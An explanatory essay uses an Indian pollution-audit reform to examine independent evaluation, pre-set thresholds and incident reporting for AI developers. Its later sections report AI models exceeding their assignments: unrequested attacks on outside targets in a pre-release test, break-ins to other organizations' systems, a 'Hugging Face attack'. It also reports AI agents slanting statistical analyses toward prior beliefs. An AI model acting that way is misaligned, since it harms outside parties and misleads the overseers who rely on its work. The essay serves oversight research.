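Since 1996, plants there that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid. An auditor could lose its license for a false report, and a plant that sent no audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

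The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
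4. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

If the colleges pick readings independently and an auditor invents ten, the colleges have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one invented reading.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over it. The false readings tended to be between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

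| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

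About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to clean up, because the regulator used its harshest penalties on them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about one plant in ten.

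The reform mainly made auditors admit what they knew or could easily have measured, so it is weaker evidence about auditors who sincerely share their clients' views. In the accounting experiments by Bazerman and colleagues, paying people for accuracy did not remove that bias. Random assignment might help because auditors could no longer hope to be rehired, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that the bonus mattered, since the pollution reported at plants in the new system jumped just when the bonus began.

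### Who picks the evaluators

AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled standard |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Terms differ, and OpenAI can ask Apollo for redactions |
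| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open |

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and a level of access to internal tools broadly similar to that of its own risk team, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

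According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Its future access might still depend on favorable reports, even though its income doesn't, because Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably decide not to do so again.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

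OpenAI named its assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models for safety risks. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to.

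In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms under which a team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers at least know there is a gap.

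OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's published principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Allowing this time is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could exploit, but it also means that readers may first hear of an adverse finding together with a reason to discount it.

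The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled who will fund the evaluators or what access they will get.

Making audits compulsory wouldn't be enough. Gujarat's were compulsory for years, and auditors still invented readings. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills Anthropic has backed, and reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants mandatory outside testing and a government agency that can block dangerous models. The Gujarat results suggest that if such a law let developers hire their auditors and negotiate the fees, auditors would still have an incentive to please their clients, whatever the penalties.

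Embedded evaluators can help with the first step, seeing the figure, because they may look where the company hasn't. But there are very few of them, and a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people can't audit a leading AI company. If six people each reviewed 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days, they would read 24,000, whereas Anthropic searched about 481 million when it looked for break-ins. By the rule of three, finding nothing in a random sample of 24,000 would only rule out rates above about 1 in 8,000.

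Re-checking audits would be easier for AI than for factories in one respect, because a second evaluator can rerun the same tests on the same saved model. But Gujarat's auditors and colleges measured pollution by a standard procedure, and there is no equally settled procedure for measuring whether a model would deceive its developer.

### Limits set in advance

A developer can decide before a test what result would stop a release. Suppose a team promises not to release its coding agent if the agent deletes files in more than 5 of 1,000 awkward tasks. The agent deletes them in 8, and somebody objects that four of those tasks were unrealistic. They may be right, but probably nobody would have looked for unrealistic tasks after a result of 3. If the team had written down which tasks counted before running the test, the result couldn't have influenced that decision.

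Choosing the scoring method after the test can make an agent that ought to fail much more likely to pass. Suppose there are five defensible methods, and each has a 30% chance of passing such an agent. If these chances were independent, the team could find a passing score 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). In practice, scores based on the same runs tend to agree, so the figure would be lower.

Some evidence for fixed rules comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large American trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the same decades,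 including the standard care that new treatments had to beat.

Fixed limits affect how people weigh a figure and, if they come with a promised consequence, whether people act on it. But a limit also gives people a number to aim for, as the readings just under Gujarat's particle limit show, and a company that sets its own limit can change it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace, and that existing tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It now publishes safety roadmaps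 and regular risk reports instead.

Critics thought the company had given up the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic makes a good point about tests, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. Its point about competitors is a less convincing reason for changing course, since it had competitors in 2023 too. The company wasn't explaining away a particular bad result, and it still paused some work that summer after its models broke into other organizations' systems. But outsiders can't rely on a promise to stop if the company can withdraw it as stopping becomes more expensive.

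OpenAI kept its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, and one of its models reached it. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, this level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level, and on September 1 it said that Astra was. OpenAI had written the definition before Astra existed, which would have made it harder to describe the same abilities as merely "High".

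The label restricted the release but didn't prevent it. The 2025 version of the framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet strengthened controls, then began a limited release two days after announcing the label. It considered the release safe enough because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

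According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. Preventing such attacks therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, though this test doesn't show that they fail.

OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first check that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and would announce the change publicly. Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The new rules may well be stricter, but a developer that rewrites its rules while assessing a model could fit them to the result.

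### Duties to report

Reporting duties are meant to make companies disclose adverse figures to outsiders. They can work well, as in California, where compulsory crash reports recorded many self-driving collisions missing from the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. But they fail when a company files a false report, as Cruise did with federal regulators.

In September OpenAI promised to report misalignment, which Mother Jones describes as AI systems acting against human intentions. The promise is voluntary, so the company decides which cases count. It also depends on staff feeling free to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. OpenAI disputes this.

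Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers must also let safety staff report dangers anonymously within the company. They can't punish those staff for taking serious concerns to the state attorney general or federal authorities, but the law doesn't give staff the same protection if they talk to a private evaluator.

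The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law. The fine of up to $1 million per violation is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

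The public will learn little from these reports. California's first annual summary, due in 2027, will contain anonymized totals and doesn't have to include how often people used the models. The state has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's September announcement had covered six incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and neither is given as a rate.

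In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's law does.

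National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the EU's separate duties for high-risk systems, such as a hospital's emergency triage program, to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers developers of the most powerful models, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

None of these duties makes a developer take a result more seriously. A developer that sincerely thinks a test is flawed can report the result on time and attach its reasons for ignoring it.

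### A second team paid to find faults

A company can also have an outside team argue against its safety case, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. This is meant to correct how the company weighs the evidence.

The best support for this comes from experiments in which people had to argue against themselves. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the death penalty experiment with new instructions. The bias disappeared among students who had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling students to be fair and unbiased did not help. In the mock lawsuit, listing the weaknesses in their own case helped students settle.

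These instructions take so little effort that any product team could try them. But participants in both experiments were students with little at stake, and the method can backfire if people have to do too much of it. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that people asked to think of many ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of the task as evidence that there were few alternatives. An engineer who has to list ten ways an agent could fail, and struggles after four, might likewise conclude that the agent is safe.

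A separate team has less of this problem because it isn't trying to defend the system. But its members have a motive to exaggerate, particularly if they earn more for each fault they report, so someone with no stake in either side has to decide which faults are real. Colleagues may also pay less attention to people whose job is to criticize. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups thought more creatively when a member really disagreed than when one played devil's advocate.

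In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

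That review shows that the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion was weak, not that the conclusion was wrong. Because METR published its criticisms, readers can check them. Adversarial review can improve how a company weighs a figure, but nothing obliges Anthropic to delay a model when METR finds its reasoning inadequate.

### AI agents as assessors

Evaluators with too much to read may hand some of the work to AI. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents for their analysis. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case, arguing that this would make the estimates easier to reproduce and check. But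 reproducible estimates can still be consistently too high or too low.

An AI agent's conclusions can lean toward its prior beliefs even though it has no financial stake in the result. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents data on medicine, elections and war in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, an agent analyzed 20,000 invented patient records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang kept the numbers the same and changed only the name of the exposure, to alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the most likely cause and vaccination as the least likely.

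In one version, the records contained a real harmful effect, which an agent could hide by making the mistake of adjusting for things that happened after the exposure, such as follow-up visits. In another version, the exposure was harmless, and the same mistake made it look dangerous. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its answer.

| Agent | Real effect: alcohol | Real effect: vaccine | No effect: alcohol | No effect: vaccine |
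|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for vaccines when the mistake hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it invented harm. Gemini showed the same pattern, but less often. A belief about how vaccines or alcohol work can't easily explain this switch, because the correct analysis was the same in every case. Claude's choices fit the pattern only when there was a real effect. Claude also ran more commands when the correct analysis gave an answer it had considered unlikely, averaging 4.5 more for vaccines and 1.1 more for alcohol.

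Clearer instructions narrowed the gap between the alcohol and vaccine results, although it remained large. GLM-5.2 originally found harm in all of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. When Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46%. This is a reason to specify the method in advance for AI assessors as well as human ones.

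Relying on prior beliefs is sometimes reasonable. For example, an agent may have good reason to doubt that a vaccine causes cancer. But a company that asks an agent what its test logs show needs to know if the answer is partly based on the agent's prior beliefs. Yang didn't ask the agents to assess AI systems, so the study can't show whether they would be lenient about models like themselves.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They describe 14 of the models as optimistic, but their score doesn't measure optimism very well:

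score = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

The study shows that the probabilities the models give for success and failure often don't add up to 100%, so the answer depends on whether people ask about success or failure. It doesn't show that the models are optimistic, because a model that gives 70% to success and 45% to failure scores +15, the same as one that gives 45% to success and 70% to failure. When the question stated a base rate, every model repeated it correctly and the inconsistency disappeared, but assessors usually have to estimate a risk because nobody knows the rate.

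Evaluators can check an AI assessor for bias more easily than a human one. An engineer who has read a report of 30 failures can't forget it and judge the same test as if it had found none. But an evaluator can give one copy of an AI assessor the real logs and another copy the same logs with the failures removed, then compare how each rates the test's method.
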